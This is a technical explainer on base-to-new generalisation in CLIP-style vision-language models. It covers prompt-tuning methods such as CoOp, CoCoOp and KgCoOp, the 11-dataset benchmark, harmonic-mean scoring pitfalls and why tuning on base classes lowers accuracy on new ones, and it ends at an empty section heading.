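# Recognising new classes after training on others: the base-to-new generalisation problem and its theory

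## What is the base-to-new problem?

Base-to-new generalisation is the problem of getting an image classifier to recognise categories that were absent from its tuning data. A developer tunes the classifier on labelled images of some categories, the base classes, and then gives it only the names of the other categories, the new classes. Researchers study the problem mainly with vision-language models, which map images and texts into one vector space. Tuning such a model usually raises its accuracy on base classes and often lowers it on new ones.

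Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the 102 flower species in the Flowers102 photograph dataset into two halves of 51. They tuned a model on 16 labelled photographs of each species in the first half (the base species), then tested it on both halves. For the second half (the new species), the model had to match each photograph to one of 51 names that had not been used in tuning. Tuning raised accuracy on the base species from 72.08% to 97.60%, but lowered it on the new species from 77.80% to 59.67%.

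### Why a new class needs a description

An ordinary image classifier could not do the second half of that test. It turns a photograph into a vector and stores one weight vector for each trained class, 51 of them in the flower case. The score of a class is the inner product of its weight vector with the image vector. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer is always one of the 51 trained species. A programmer can add a 52nd weight vector, but it would start at random values and only training could change them, so without images of the new species its score would carry no information. The species' name doesn't help either, because, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, this kind of training converts a label such as "goldfish" into a number and discards the word's meaning.

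The remedy is side information, which describes every class, base or new, in a form that a program can compare with an image. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) gave an early formal version, which represents each class by a list of semantic features. Its toy example uses five yes-or-no questions about an animal: whether it has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly. A dog has the code (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Prediction takes two steps. A first function, learned from examples of the base classes, predicts the five answers from the input. A second function finds the class whose stored code is nearest to the predicted one. A model that has learned what fur and tails look like on other animals can therefore identify a dog without having had a picture of one. The scheme assumes that no two classes share a code, and five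 questions are too few for that, since a cat would get the same answers as a dog.

Real datasets use longer descriptions. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, assembled over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, each kind described by 85 attributes that came from human judgements. People have to supply these attributes for every class, which is a lot of work when there are thousands of classes. Word vectors take less work, because a program computes them from the way words occur in text. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, used 500-dimensional word vectors to describe about 20,000 new classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Using the class name as plain text takes the least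 work, but the model must be able to relate text to images.

### How CLIP assigns an image to a name

CLIP is the vision-language model on which most of this research rests. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it at OpenAI from two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs. It pushed up the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text, and pushed down the similarity between the image and every other text in the batch. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular.)

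Classification reuses this ability to match:

1. The image encoder turns the photograph *x* into a vector $v$.
2. For each of the $K$ candidate classes, the text encoder turns a prompt such as "a photo of a tulip" into a vector $w_k$.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between $v$ and each $w_k$.
4. It divides the similarities by a number $\tau$, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one.

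In one line:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(v, w_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(v, w_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The temperature $\tau$ affects how high that probability is, but not which class has it. Suppose two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. At $\tau = 0.07$, Radford and colleagues' starting value for training, the first class gets a probability of about 67%. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, with a minimum of 0.01. At that minimum, the first class gets more than 99%.

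This is still a linear classifier with one weight vector per class, but the text encoder produces the weights from words, so adding a class requires a new line of text and no images. Replacing the 51 base class names with the 51 new ones replaces the whole classifier. The untuned model, used in this way, is called the zero-shot classifier.

CLIP depends on class names and cannot classify images without them. Radford and colleagues found that the released version of Flowers102 did not seem to include names, only numbered labels. Names can also be ambiguous. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in a dataset of pets and an athlete elsewhere, and ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. A prompt can supply the missing context, as in "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet".

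How much is a name worth compared with labelled images? Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, answer with a simple probabilistic model. The images of a class scatter around an unknown centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the vector of the class name falls around the same centre with variance $s^2$. Given $n$ labelled images with average $\bar{x}$ and a name with vector $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

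$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\, t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

so the name counts as $\kappa$ extra images. For CLIP they put $\kappa$ at about 4, because Radford and colleagues had found that the zero-shot classifier matches, on average over many datasets, a linear classifier trained on four images per class. Flowers102 is a poor case for names: there, a linear classifier trained on a single image per species already did better. The formula also shows how unequal the two groups are. With 16 images and $\kappa = 4$, the name supplies a fifth of the evidence about a base class. For a new class $n$ is zero and the name supplies all of it, so an error in the position of the text vector has nothing to correct it.

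### What prompt tuning changes

The wording of a prompt has a surprisingly large effect. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues gained more than five percentage points by putting the word "a" before the class name. Finding good wordings by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and their 2021 method, Context Optimization or CoOp, hands the search to an optimiser. It keeps the class name and replaces the words around it by $M$ vectors of numbers:

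$$t_k = [v_1][v_2]\dots[v_M][\text{name}_k]$$

Each $v_m$ has the same length as CLIP's word vectors but need not correspond to any actual word. The text encoder $g$ turns the whole sequence into a class vector $g(t_k)$, which replaces $w_k$ in CLIP's formula. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the labelled base images, where $y$ is the correct class. The optimiser backpropagates the error through the text encoder but updates only the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$, leaving both encoders unchanged. This method is called prompt tuning. With four context vectors of 512 numbers each, it adjusts only 2,048 numbers in a model of about 150 million.

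All 51 base species share the tuned vectors, and only the name at the end of the sequence differs. To get a class vector for a 52nd species, one writes its name after the same vectors and runs the text encoder. CoOp also has a variant that learns separate context vectors for each class, which suits some fine-grained datasets. This variant has no learned context vectors for a new class, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of their 2022 experiments.

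A shared prompt can be applied to a new class name, but it may not work well there. The loss is computed only from base names and base images, so an optimiser can choose context vectors that separate the 51 base species but move the class vectors of the other 51 to worse positions, without increasing the loss. CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the test photographs have the same vectors before and after tuning. The whole fall in accuracy on the new flowers, from 77.80% to 59.67%, must therefore come from changes in the class vectors.

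### Five settings

Several older research problems also involve classes without training images. They differ in what information the system has when it receives an image of such a class, and in what it must output.

| Setting | What the system has about new classes at test time | Test images | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot learning | A description of each | New classes only | The name of a new class |
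| Generalised zero-shot learning | A description of each | Base and new, mixed | One name from the joint list |
| Open-set recognition | Nothing | Known and unknown, mixed | The name of a known class, or "unknown" |
| Open-world recognition | Nothing at first, labelled images later | Known and unknown, mixed, over a period of time | The name of a known class, or "unknown"; later also the names of classes added since |
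| Base-to-new generalisation | The name of each | Base and new, in separate tests | One name from the list of the image's own group |

Classical zero-shot learning tests only on new classes. Chao and colleagues objected that base classes are often more common in real life, so a system will keep encountering them. They argued for the generalised setting, in which an image may belong to either group and the system must choose among all the class names. Neither setting specifies what the developer knows about the new classes during training. In *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018) separate three cases. Some methods train with descriptions of the new classes, for instance to generate artificial examples of them. Others also use unlabelled images of the new classes. In the third case, which Le Cacheux and colleagues adopt, training uses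 neither, which is the strictest reading of "new".

Open-set recognition provides no descriptions of the new classes. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that nearly all experiments in computer vision had assumed a closed set, with every test class known at training time. In open-set recognition, the system must name the classes it knows and reject the rest, so a tulip and a truck can both be labelled "unknown". Boult warns in *Learning and the Unknown* that a model may not be uncertain about an unknown object, so rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough.

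Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, extended this to a system that adds classes over time. The system keeps a list of known classes and gives the label 0 to any image that its novelty detector assigns to none of them. People then label the rejected images. If they find *m* new classes, a learning procedure adds *m* recognition functions without retraining the rest, the list grows by *m* classes, and the cycle repeats. Adding a class to this system requires labelled images, whereas in the base-to-new setting the class name is enough.

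The new half of the base-to-new test has the same form as classical zero-shot learning. The full test also covers the base half, and it starts from a model that could already name the classes in both halves before tuning. It is lenient in one respect, because the tester decides which list of names goes with each image. For a photograph of a new flower, the model chooses between the correct name and 50 wrong ones, all from the new half, so it never has to determine whether the flower is base or new.

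### From attribute tables to class names

The idea of recognising a class from its description is a little older than the name "zero-shot". Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) called it "zero-data learning" in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, and tried it on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. Palatucci and colleagues trained a model on brain scans of people thinking about 58 words, then tested whether it could choose which of two new words a held-out scan belonged to. It was right 80.9% of the time with descriptions built from human answers to 218 questions per word, where guessing would give 50%. With descriptions built from word counts in a large body of text, it was right 69.7% of the time, an early sign that the quality of the descriptions limits the result. Lampert and colleagues applied the approach to photographs in the same year as the brain-scan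 study, and attributes and word vectors remained the usual descriptions for the next decade.

CLIP made hand-built tables unnecessary in 2021, and CoOp followed within months. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, but it was tested only on classes that had tuning images. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each dataset in half and found that CoOp lost accuracy on the half it had not been tuned on. The setup has hardly changed since. *PPOM* (2026) describes the even split as the standard protocol, and *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) still starts from a single prompt, shared by all classes, between two frozen encoders.

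The systems of 2009 relied on training on base classes for any ability to recognise new ones. CLIP, a pretrained model, can name new classes before any tuning, so researchers now also ask how much of that ability tuning destroys. "New" also has a weaker meaning now, since it only means that a class had no images in the tuning set. Tulips, for example, can count as a new class even though CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs may well include them.

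## How are base and new performance measured?

The flower experiment was one part of the standard test, which Zhou and colleagues ran on 11 datasets. The test gives two accuracies for each dataset. These can be hard to interpret because the two halves of a dataset are rarely equally difficult and papers combine the accuracies in different ways.

### The standard test

The test has six steps:

1. Take 11 image datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 contain objects of many kinds. OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft each contain closely related categories. SUN397 covers scenes, UCF101 human actions, DTD textures and EuroSAT satellite images of land use.
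2. Split the classes of each dataset into two equal groups, base and new.
3. Draw 16 labelled training images at random for each base class.
4. Tune the model on these images only. Zhou and colleagues used CLIP with ViT-B/16, the best image encoder available for it.
5. Test on the dataset's original test images, once with the base classes and base names only, and once with the new classes and new names only.
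6. Do this for three runs and average the results.

The datasets differ greatly in size. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) lists 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images for ImageNet, 47 classes and 1,692 test images for DTD, and 10 classes and 8,100 test images for EuroSAT. A method tunes on 8,000 images for ImageNet and 80 for EuroSAT. Random guessing among the new class names would be right 0.2% of the time on ImageNet and 20% on EuroSAT. The usual average still gives all 11 datasets equal weight.

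Zhou and colleagues compared untuned CLIP, their earlier method CoOp, and a new method, CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each image. The table gives the methods' accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | CLIP base | CLIP new | CoOp base | CoOp new | CoCoOp base | CoCoOp new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 69.34 | 74.22 | 82.69 | 63.22 | 80.47 | 71.69 |
| DTD | 53.24 | 59.90 | 79.44 | 41.18 | 77.01 | 56.00 |
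| EuroSAT | 56.48 | 64.05 | 92.19 | 54.74 | 87.49 | 60.04 |
| OxfordPets | 91.17 | 97.26 | 93.67 | 95.29 | 95.20 | 97.69 |
| ImageNet | 72.43 | 68.14 | 76.47 | 67.88 | 75.98 | 70.43 |

CoOp was less accurate than untuned CLIP on new classes in all 11 datasets, but the size of the drop varied widely. On DTD, accuracy on new textures fell from above 50% to below 50%, while the drop was about two points on OxfordPets and a quarter of a point on ImageNet. Tuning on base classes can avoid harming new ones, since CoCoOp beat CLIP on both base and new classes in OxfordPets and ImageNet. Tuning can also lower base accuracy, as on Food101, where CoOp scored 88.33% on base classes and CLIP scored 90.10%.

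### One score for two accuracies

To rank methods, Zhou and colleagues combined the two accuracies into their harmonic mean (HM), a score already in use in zero-shot learning. For CoOp's averages it is

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2 \times 82.69 \times 63.22}{82.69 + 63.22} = 71.66$$

CLIP's harmonic mean is 71.70, practically equal to CoOp's, although CoOp is 13 points better on base classes and 11 points worse on new ones. The harmonic mean can't help a developer choose between them, because CoOp is the better choice if users mostly send pictures of base classes and CLIP is better if the developer expects many new classes.

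The tie is easier to understand if one writes the harmonic mean in terms of the ordinary average $m$ of the two accuracies and the difference $g$ between them:

$$\mathrm{HM} = m - \frac{g^2}{4m}$$

CoOp's ordinary average is 72.96, more than a point above CLIP's 71.78. The difference between CoOp's two accuracies then lowers its score by 1.30 points, while CLIP's score falls by only 0.08. This penalty grows with the square of the difference and is the same whichever accuracy is higher.

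The harmonic mean also rises more when the lower of the two accuracies improves than when the higher one does. Starting from CoOp's accuracies, an extra point on new classes raises it by about 0.64, and an extra point on base classes raises it by about 0.38. CoCoOp's base accuracy was 2.22 points lower than CoOp's and its new accuracy was 8.47 points higher, so its harmonic mean rose to 75.83.

### Why the transfer gap misleads

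The transfer gap is a model's error on new classes minus its error on base classes, or equivalently its base accuracy minus its new accuracy. CoOp's average gap is 82.69 − 63.22 = 19.47 points. This number combines three things, so it is not a direct measure of the damage that tuning did to the new classes.

One of them is the difficulty of the split. CLIP has not been tuned on either half, so the labels "base" and "new" are arbitrary for it. Its accuracy is still 4.88 points higher on the new half, a gap of −4.88. The new half is easier for CLIP on nine of the 11 datasets, all but ImageNet and Caltech101. CoOp's gap of 19.47 points has to be compared with this starting point, which gives a change of 19.47 − (−4.88) = 24.35 points.

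That change has two parts. If $b_0$ and $n_0$ are the base and new accuracies before tuning and $b_1$ and $n_1$ those after it, then

$$(b_1 - n_1) - (b_0 - n_0) = (b_1 - b_0) + (n_0 - n_1)$$

The first bracket on the right is the base gain, which is 13.35 points for CoOp. The second is the tuning loss on new classes, which is 11.00 points. More than half of the change in the gap therefore comes from improvement on base classes, and only the tuning loss is harmful.

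| Dataset | CLIP's gap | CoOp's gap | Change | Base gain | Tuning loss on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | −4.88 | 19.47 | 24.35 | 13.35 | 11.00 |
| DTD | −6.66 | 38.26 | 44.92 | 26.20 | 18.72 |
| EuroSAT | −7.57 | 37.45 | 45.02 | 35.71 | 9.31 |
| OxfordPets | −6.09 | −1.62 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 1.97 |
| ImageNet | 4.29 | 8.59 | 4.30 | 4.04 | 0.26 |

CoOp has nearly the same gap on DTD and EuroSAT, but tuning lowered new accuracy twice as much on DTD. On OxfordPets the gap is negative, meaning accuracy is higher on new classes than on base classes, even though tuning lowered new accuracy by almost two points. Half of the gap on ImageNet existed before tuning.

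This matters for theory as well as for benchmarks, because a mathematical limit on the transfer gap does not limit the tuning loss. A method could reduce CoOp's gap to zero by letting base accuracy fall from 82.69% to 63.22%, without classifying any more new-class images correctly.

One weakness of the tuning loss is that it depends on the quality of the untuned model's prompts. Zhou and colleagues point out that CLIP's hand-written prompts had been intensively adjusted for each dataset using all the test classes, including those the benchmark later calls new. CoOp's prompt did not have this advantage. Some of the 11.00 points may therefore reflect CLIP's better prompts, but how many cannot be determined from the published numbers.

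### Averaging over datasets

There are two ways to combine the results from 11 datasets into a single harmonic mean score. Zhou and colleagues averaged the base and new accuracies separately over the datasets, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The alternative is to take the harmonic mean for each dataset and average the 11 results. This never gives a higher score, and it gives a lower one whenever the ratio of base to new accuracy varies between datasets. For example, if a model scores 90% on base and 50% on new classes in one dataset, and 50% and 90% in another, each dataset has a harmonic mean of 64.3%, so the alternative gives 64.3%. Zhou and colleagues' method gives 70%, because the two imbalances cancel out when the accuracies are averaged.

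Abbas and colleagues report both versions for their own method, 81.12 with per-dataset harmonic means and 81.33 with averaged accuracies. Switching from averaged accuracies to per-dataset harmonic means lowers CoOp's score more, from 71.66 to 70.83, but lowers CLIP's only from 71.70 to 71.59. The near-tie between CoOp and CLIP is therefore partly due to averaging the accuracies first. With per-dataset harmonic means, CoOp trails by 0.76 points.

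Differences of this size are as large as the gains that many papers report. Marouf and colleagues used both procedures in one column of their main results, with a note explaining which rows use which. The column gives 77.01 for the published version of KgCoOp, a prompt-tuning method, and 76.76 for KgCoOp after their additional training, an apparent loss of 0.25. When they average per-dataset harmonic means for both versions, the additional training shows a gain of 0.05.

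*Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) uses a third procedure, which computes a harmonic mean for each run and then averages 21 of these means. The paper warns that much of the standard deviation across the 21 values comes from some datasets being harder than others, so it does not measure how much a result would change if one repeated the experiment.

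### Differences between runs

Two runs of the same method can differ because of the 16 images drawn for each class, the starting values of the prompt and the training order. Results on EuroSAT vary the most. Its new half has only five classes, so each makes up roughly a fifth of the score. If tuning moves one class vector so far that the model misclassifies every image in that class, new accuracy drops by about 20 points on EuroSAT and by nearly two points on average over the 11 datasets. More test images would not reduce this variation, since EuroSAT already has thousands.

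The reported standard deviations vary by method and dataset. Over three runs, Abbas and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.89 points in accuracy on new classes for EuroSAT and 0.18 for ImageNet. When Marouf and colleagues reran CoOp, its harmonic mean on EuroSAT had a standard deviation of 5.75.

Huang, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models*, noticed the problem and averaged six runs instead of three. Their method had an average new accuracy of 75.63%, against 74.95% for PromptSRC, the best of the earlier methods they tested. But the improvement on EuroSAT was 7.68 points, which alone raises the average by 0.70. Over the other ten datasets the two methods are level, at 75.22% and 75.24%. This suggests that the new method helps on satellite images, if the six runs are representative, and makes no difference on average elsewhere.

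An advantage on EuroSAT can also disappear with a minor change in settings, such as batch size. Marouf and colleagues' method scored 2.30 points higher than its predecessor when they trained CoOp's prompts in batches of 32 images. With batches of 128, it scored 0.40 points lower, and the standard deviation was about four points.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Many papers copy the scores of older methods from the original publications and run only their own method. This works if everyone has followed the same procedure, but reruns suggest that they often have not. Huang and colleagues obtained an average accuracy on new classes of 72.60% for CoCoOp, where Zhou and colleagues had published 71.69%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the aircraft dataset, on which the rerun reached 33.38% instead of 23.71%. This is probably not due to chance, because the rerun used 16 context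 vectors while the original used four, and Zhou and colleagues had observed that longer prompts help on the aircraft dataset. Marouf and colleagues' rerun of CoOp on Flowers102 gave a harmonic mean of 80.51, compared with the published 74.06. The gap is four times the standard deviation between their runs, so the set-up must have differed here too.

Even the copied numbers do not always agree. *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmonic mean of 79.62 for PromptSRC, just below the 79.70 of its own method. *PETR* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and Abbas and colleagues both report 79.97, which would put PromptSRC ahead. Most of the discrepancy in new accuracy again comes from EuroSAT, where one version has 68.33% and the other 73.90%.

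Studies also differ in which classes count as base. In *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation*, Sang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used automatically generated splits instead of the 2022 ones, and four images per class instead of 16. They state that their figures cannot be compared with published results. For example, CoOp's harmonic mean on DTD was 62.6 in their first run and 59.5 in their second, but 54.24 in the original test, which had four times as many images per class. Their method beat CoOp by 0.6 points in the first run and by 3.9 in the second.

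Finally, some methods use information about the new classes that others don't. Cai and colleagues train one of their two prompts on unlabelled images of the new classes. In their results, they mark the methods that do this, which include the two with the highest scores. CoOp and CoCoOp don't use such images, so a difference in harmonic means is weak evidence about which tuning method is better.

New-class results can also influence a method's settings. Marouf and colleagues blend two prompts and found that base classes alone cannot identify the best proportion, so they chose it on Flowers102 and Caltech101 and kept both datasets in the reported average. The effect seems small in this case, since on eight datasets not used to choose the proportion, the fixed proportion scored only 0.18 points below the best proportion for each dataset.

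### Two related tests

Papers often report two further results beside base and new accuracy, and the word "generalisation" can hide how different they are.

In cross-dataset transfer, a method learns its prompt on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and applies it unchanged to the other ten datasets. The new classes come from another collection and often from another kind of task, such as recognising textures. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 63.88% for CoOp and 65.74% for CoCoOp, but gave no figure for untuned CLIP. Ghiasvand and colleagues list zero-shot accuracies for the same ten datasets, which average 65.0%. If the two sets of figures are comparable, CoOp loses only about one point to untuned CLIP on other datasets, far less than the 11 points it loses within a dataset.

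These percentages are not directly comparable with base-to-new scores, because the model chooses among all the class names in a dataset rather than half of them. On EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP scores 47.5% when choosing among ten names, but 56.48% and 64.05% in the base-to-new test, where it chooses among five at a time.

In domain generalisation, the classes stay the same but the style or source of the images changes. The method again learns from ImageNet and is tested on four variants of it: a newly collected test set, sketches, photographs that are unusually hard for models to classify, and renditions such as drawings of the objects. CoOp outperforms untuned CLIP on all four, with an average of 59.28% against 57.18%. Every class had tuning images, so the result gives no evidence about new classes.

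## Why does training on base classes lower accuracy on new ones, and what reduces the loss?

CoOp loses an average of 11 points of accuracy on new classes because its training objective measures only how well the prompt separates the base classes. Later methods give the prompt more information, penalise drifting from CLIP, tune the image encoder's input as well, or train two prompts with different aims. Some of them now beat untuned CLIP on both base and new classes.

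### How base training moves the new class vectors

Let $f_k$ be the vector that the text encoder computes from the tuned prompt and the name of class $k$, scaled to length 1. For a training image with vector $v$ and correct class $y$, the cross-entropy loss $L_{CE}$ has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial f_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(p_k - [k=y]\big)\,v$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent steps against the derivative. It pulls the correct class vector towards the image and pushes every other base vector away, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave to that class.

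CoOp cannot move the class vectors one by one, since it can only adjust the shared context vectors. A small change $\delta$ in the context moves all of them at once:

$$\Delta f_k \approx J_k\,\delta$$

The matrix $J_k$ holds the derivatives of $f_k$ with respect to the context. The optimiser fits $\delta$ to the base classes without using any image or name from a new class $n$, but the vector of that class still moves by $J_n\delta$.

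This side effect can help or hurt accuracy on new classes. A context that comes to mean "satellite photograph" would probably help with every kind of land use, including kinds absent from training. But if a context exaggerates whatever distinguishes a cathedral from an arrival gate, two base classes in SUN397, there is no particular reason to expect it to help with wind farms. On SUN397, CoOp raised base accuracy from 69.36% to 80.60% and lowered new accuracy from 75.35% to 65.89%.

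Training continues to change the model after it classifies every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy loss still falls as the correct class's lead grows. For example, with two classes and CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 0.0067 when the correct class leads by 0.05 in cosine similarity, and about 0.00005 when it leads by 0.10. Marouf and colleagues point out that cross-entropy therefore tends to widen the angles between base classes, which discards the smaller similarities that CLIP had learned between related classes.

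Shorter training seems to lower accuracy on new classes less. In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained CoOp for only 10 epochs (passes through the training images). Its accuracy was 80.82% on base classes and 69.68% on new ones, compared with the 82.69% and 63.22% that Zhou and colleagues had published. Other settings may have differed between the two sets of runs, so the gain of about six points on new classes is a rough guide to the effect of training time.

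The number of tuned values has a less consistent effect. When Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors instead of four on ImageNet, accuracy on new classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%. But when Marouf and colleagues went from eight context vectors to 16, the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy rose on all four datasets they tried.

Rajoli, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *SAMPLe*, suspect that small prompts are especially likely to end in a sharp minimum, where a slight change in the prompt raises the loss steeply. Their optimiser builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for prompt values $\theta$ that solve

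$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_{CE}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

so that the loss stays low throughout a small neighbourhood of radius $\rho$. They report that their version improves CoOp, CoCoOp and several other methods. The loss inside the formula still comes from base images, however, so a flat minimum offers only indirect protection to new classes.

### Prompts that depend on the image or the class name

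Zhou and colleagues blamed CoOp's failure on its fixed context, which the optimiser fits to one particular set of classes. Their 2022 method, CoCoOp, gives each image a context of its own. A small network called the Meta-Net takes the image vector and outputs a single vector $h(x)$, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$t_k(x) = [v_1+h(x)]\,[v_2+h(x)]\dots[v_M+h(x)]\,[\text{name}_k]$$

The Meta-Net compresses 512 numbers to 32 and expands them back to 512, which brings CoCoOp's total to 34,816 tuned values. The CoOp prompt with 60 context vectors, which has 30,720 tuned values, was a control for this increase. Its accuracy on new ImageNet classes was 65.34%, against 70.43% for CoCoOp, so the number of tuned values alone does not explain the improvement on that dataset.

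CoCoOp was more accurate than CoOp on new classes in all 11 datasets, but less accurate than untuned CLIP in seven. It is also slow, because the text encoder must process every class prompt again for each image. Zhou and colleagues trained it on one image at a time.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Meta-Net's image vector with a vector of random noise, the same for every image, and accuracy rose on both base and new classes. With a constant input, the Meta-Net adds a constant to the context vectors, so the prompt is again fixed, and CoOp could in principle have learned it. The Meta-Net may therefore help by changing the course of training, whatever its input.

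Training time probably explains another part of CoCoOp's lead over CoOp. Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp for 10 epochs and reported 71.69% accuracy on new classes. That is 8.47 points above their own figure for CoOp, but only 2.01 points above what Zhang and colleagues got by training CoOp for 10 epochs. On ImageNet the harmonic means are almost equal, at 73.10 for CoCoOp and 72.99 for the 10-epoch CoOp.

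Zhang and colleagues then tried other inputs to the Meta-Net. The average image vector of each class worked much better than the vector of the individual image, but computing it for a new class requires images of that class. A text vector of the class name came close to the same accuracy and requires no images. Their method, CaPT, uses this input. If $e_k$ is the text vector of the name of class $k$, the prompt is

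$$t_k = [v_1+h(e_k)]\dots[v_M+h(e_k)]\,[\text{name}_k]$$

Every class has its own context, and a new class needs only a name to get one. The text encoder processes each class once instead of once per image. CaPT also changes the loss by subtracting a margin from the class scores in the denominator of the softmax. The margin is larger for names that resemble the correct one, which reduces the pressure during training to push similar base classes far apart.

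Adding CaPT to CoOp raised base accuracy from 80.82% to 81.32% and new accuracy from 69.68% to 73.92%. Aircraft and satellite images accounted for more than half of the gain on new classes. When Zhang and colleagues added CaPT to KgCoOp, average new accuracy rose by 1.19 points, but only because accuracy on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, rose from 57.17% to 72.33%. Average new accuracy on the other ten datasets fell by 0.2 points. Outside satellite images, CaPT therefore seems to add little to a method like KgCoOp, which already keeps its prompt close to CLIP.

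### A penalty for leaving CLIP

KgCoOp, from 2023, adds such a restraint to the objective. Let $w_k$ be the class vector that untuned CLIP computes from a hand-written prompt, and let $C$ be the number of base classes. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda R, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\cos(f_k, w_k)$$

The penalty $R$ is zero when every tuned vector points the same way as its untuned counterpart. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives CoOp, and a very large $\lambda$ keeps the class vectors as close to CLIP's as the prompt allows. The sum includes only base classes, but the penalty indirectly helps new class vectors too by limiting how far the shared prompt can move.

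KgCoOp's published accuracy averages 80.73% on base classes and 73.60% on new ones. Compared with CLIP, it gains 85% as much accuracy as CoOp does on base classes and loses only 6% as much on new ones. Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they trained both methods in the same code. In their 10-epoch runs, KgCoOp was 3.60 points more accurate than CoOp on new classes and 0.26 points more accurate on base classes. Nearly half of the difference on new classes came from the aircraft dataset.

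### Opposing gradients

If cross-entropy moves the class vectors away from CLIP's and the penalty moves them back, a single prompt has to be a compromise between the two. To measure this conflict, Marouf and colleagues started from finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompts and trained them with both terms. They then computed the gradient of each term over the whole training set and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of −1 means that any small step that reduces one term increases the other.

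| Dataset | Starting from CoOp | Starting from KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

All eight values are negative, but training itself produces this result. Where an optimiser has minimised $L_{CE} + \lambda R$, the gradient of the sum is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{CE} = -\lambda \nabla R$$

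and the cosine is exactly −1 unless both gradients vanish. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the weaker values to incomplete convergence and to a further term in their loss. The measurement confirms that the two terms have different minima. It is weaker evidence of a conflict between base and new accuracy, because $R$ involves only base names. A more direct test would use the gradient of the loss on labelled images of new classes.

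The size of the conflict also had almost no correlation with how much a dataset gained from separating the two aims (−0.05 across the eight pairs).

In their other experiment, they tested whether a better loss could help a single prompt. They tried seven changes on Caltech101 and Flowers102, with one run per setting, and kept the best setting of each change. The largest gain in harmonic mean was 0.40 points on Caltech101 and 0.36 on Flowers102. Retuning $\lambda$ alone gained 0.22 and 0.26 points.

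Two of the changes each raised one accuracy on Flowers102 but lowered the other, and both reduced the harmonic mean. The starting accuracy was 94.21% on base classes and 75.46% on new ones. Training the prompt to imitate CLIP's own predictions lowered base accuracy to 87.46% and raised new accuracy to 76.17%. CLIP classifies only about 72% of the base flowers correctly, so the prompt learned CLIP's uncertainty along with its knowledge. Weakening the penalty during training raised base accuracy to 94.68% and lowered new accuracy to 72.84%.

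Marouf and colleagues base their claim that no loss function can do better on single runs on two datasets, which is narrow evidence. PromptSRC also trains one set of prompts under a combined loss, and its average scores are far above those of KgCoOp. PromptSRC tunes the image side too, so the limit Marouf and colleagues describe may apply only to small text prompts.

### Two prompts, merged at test time

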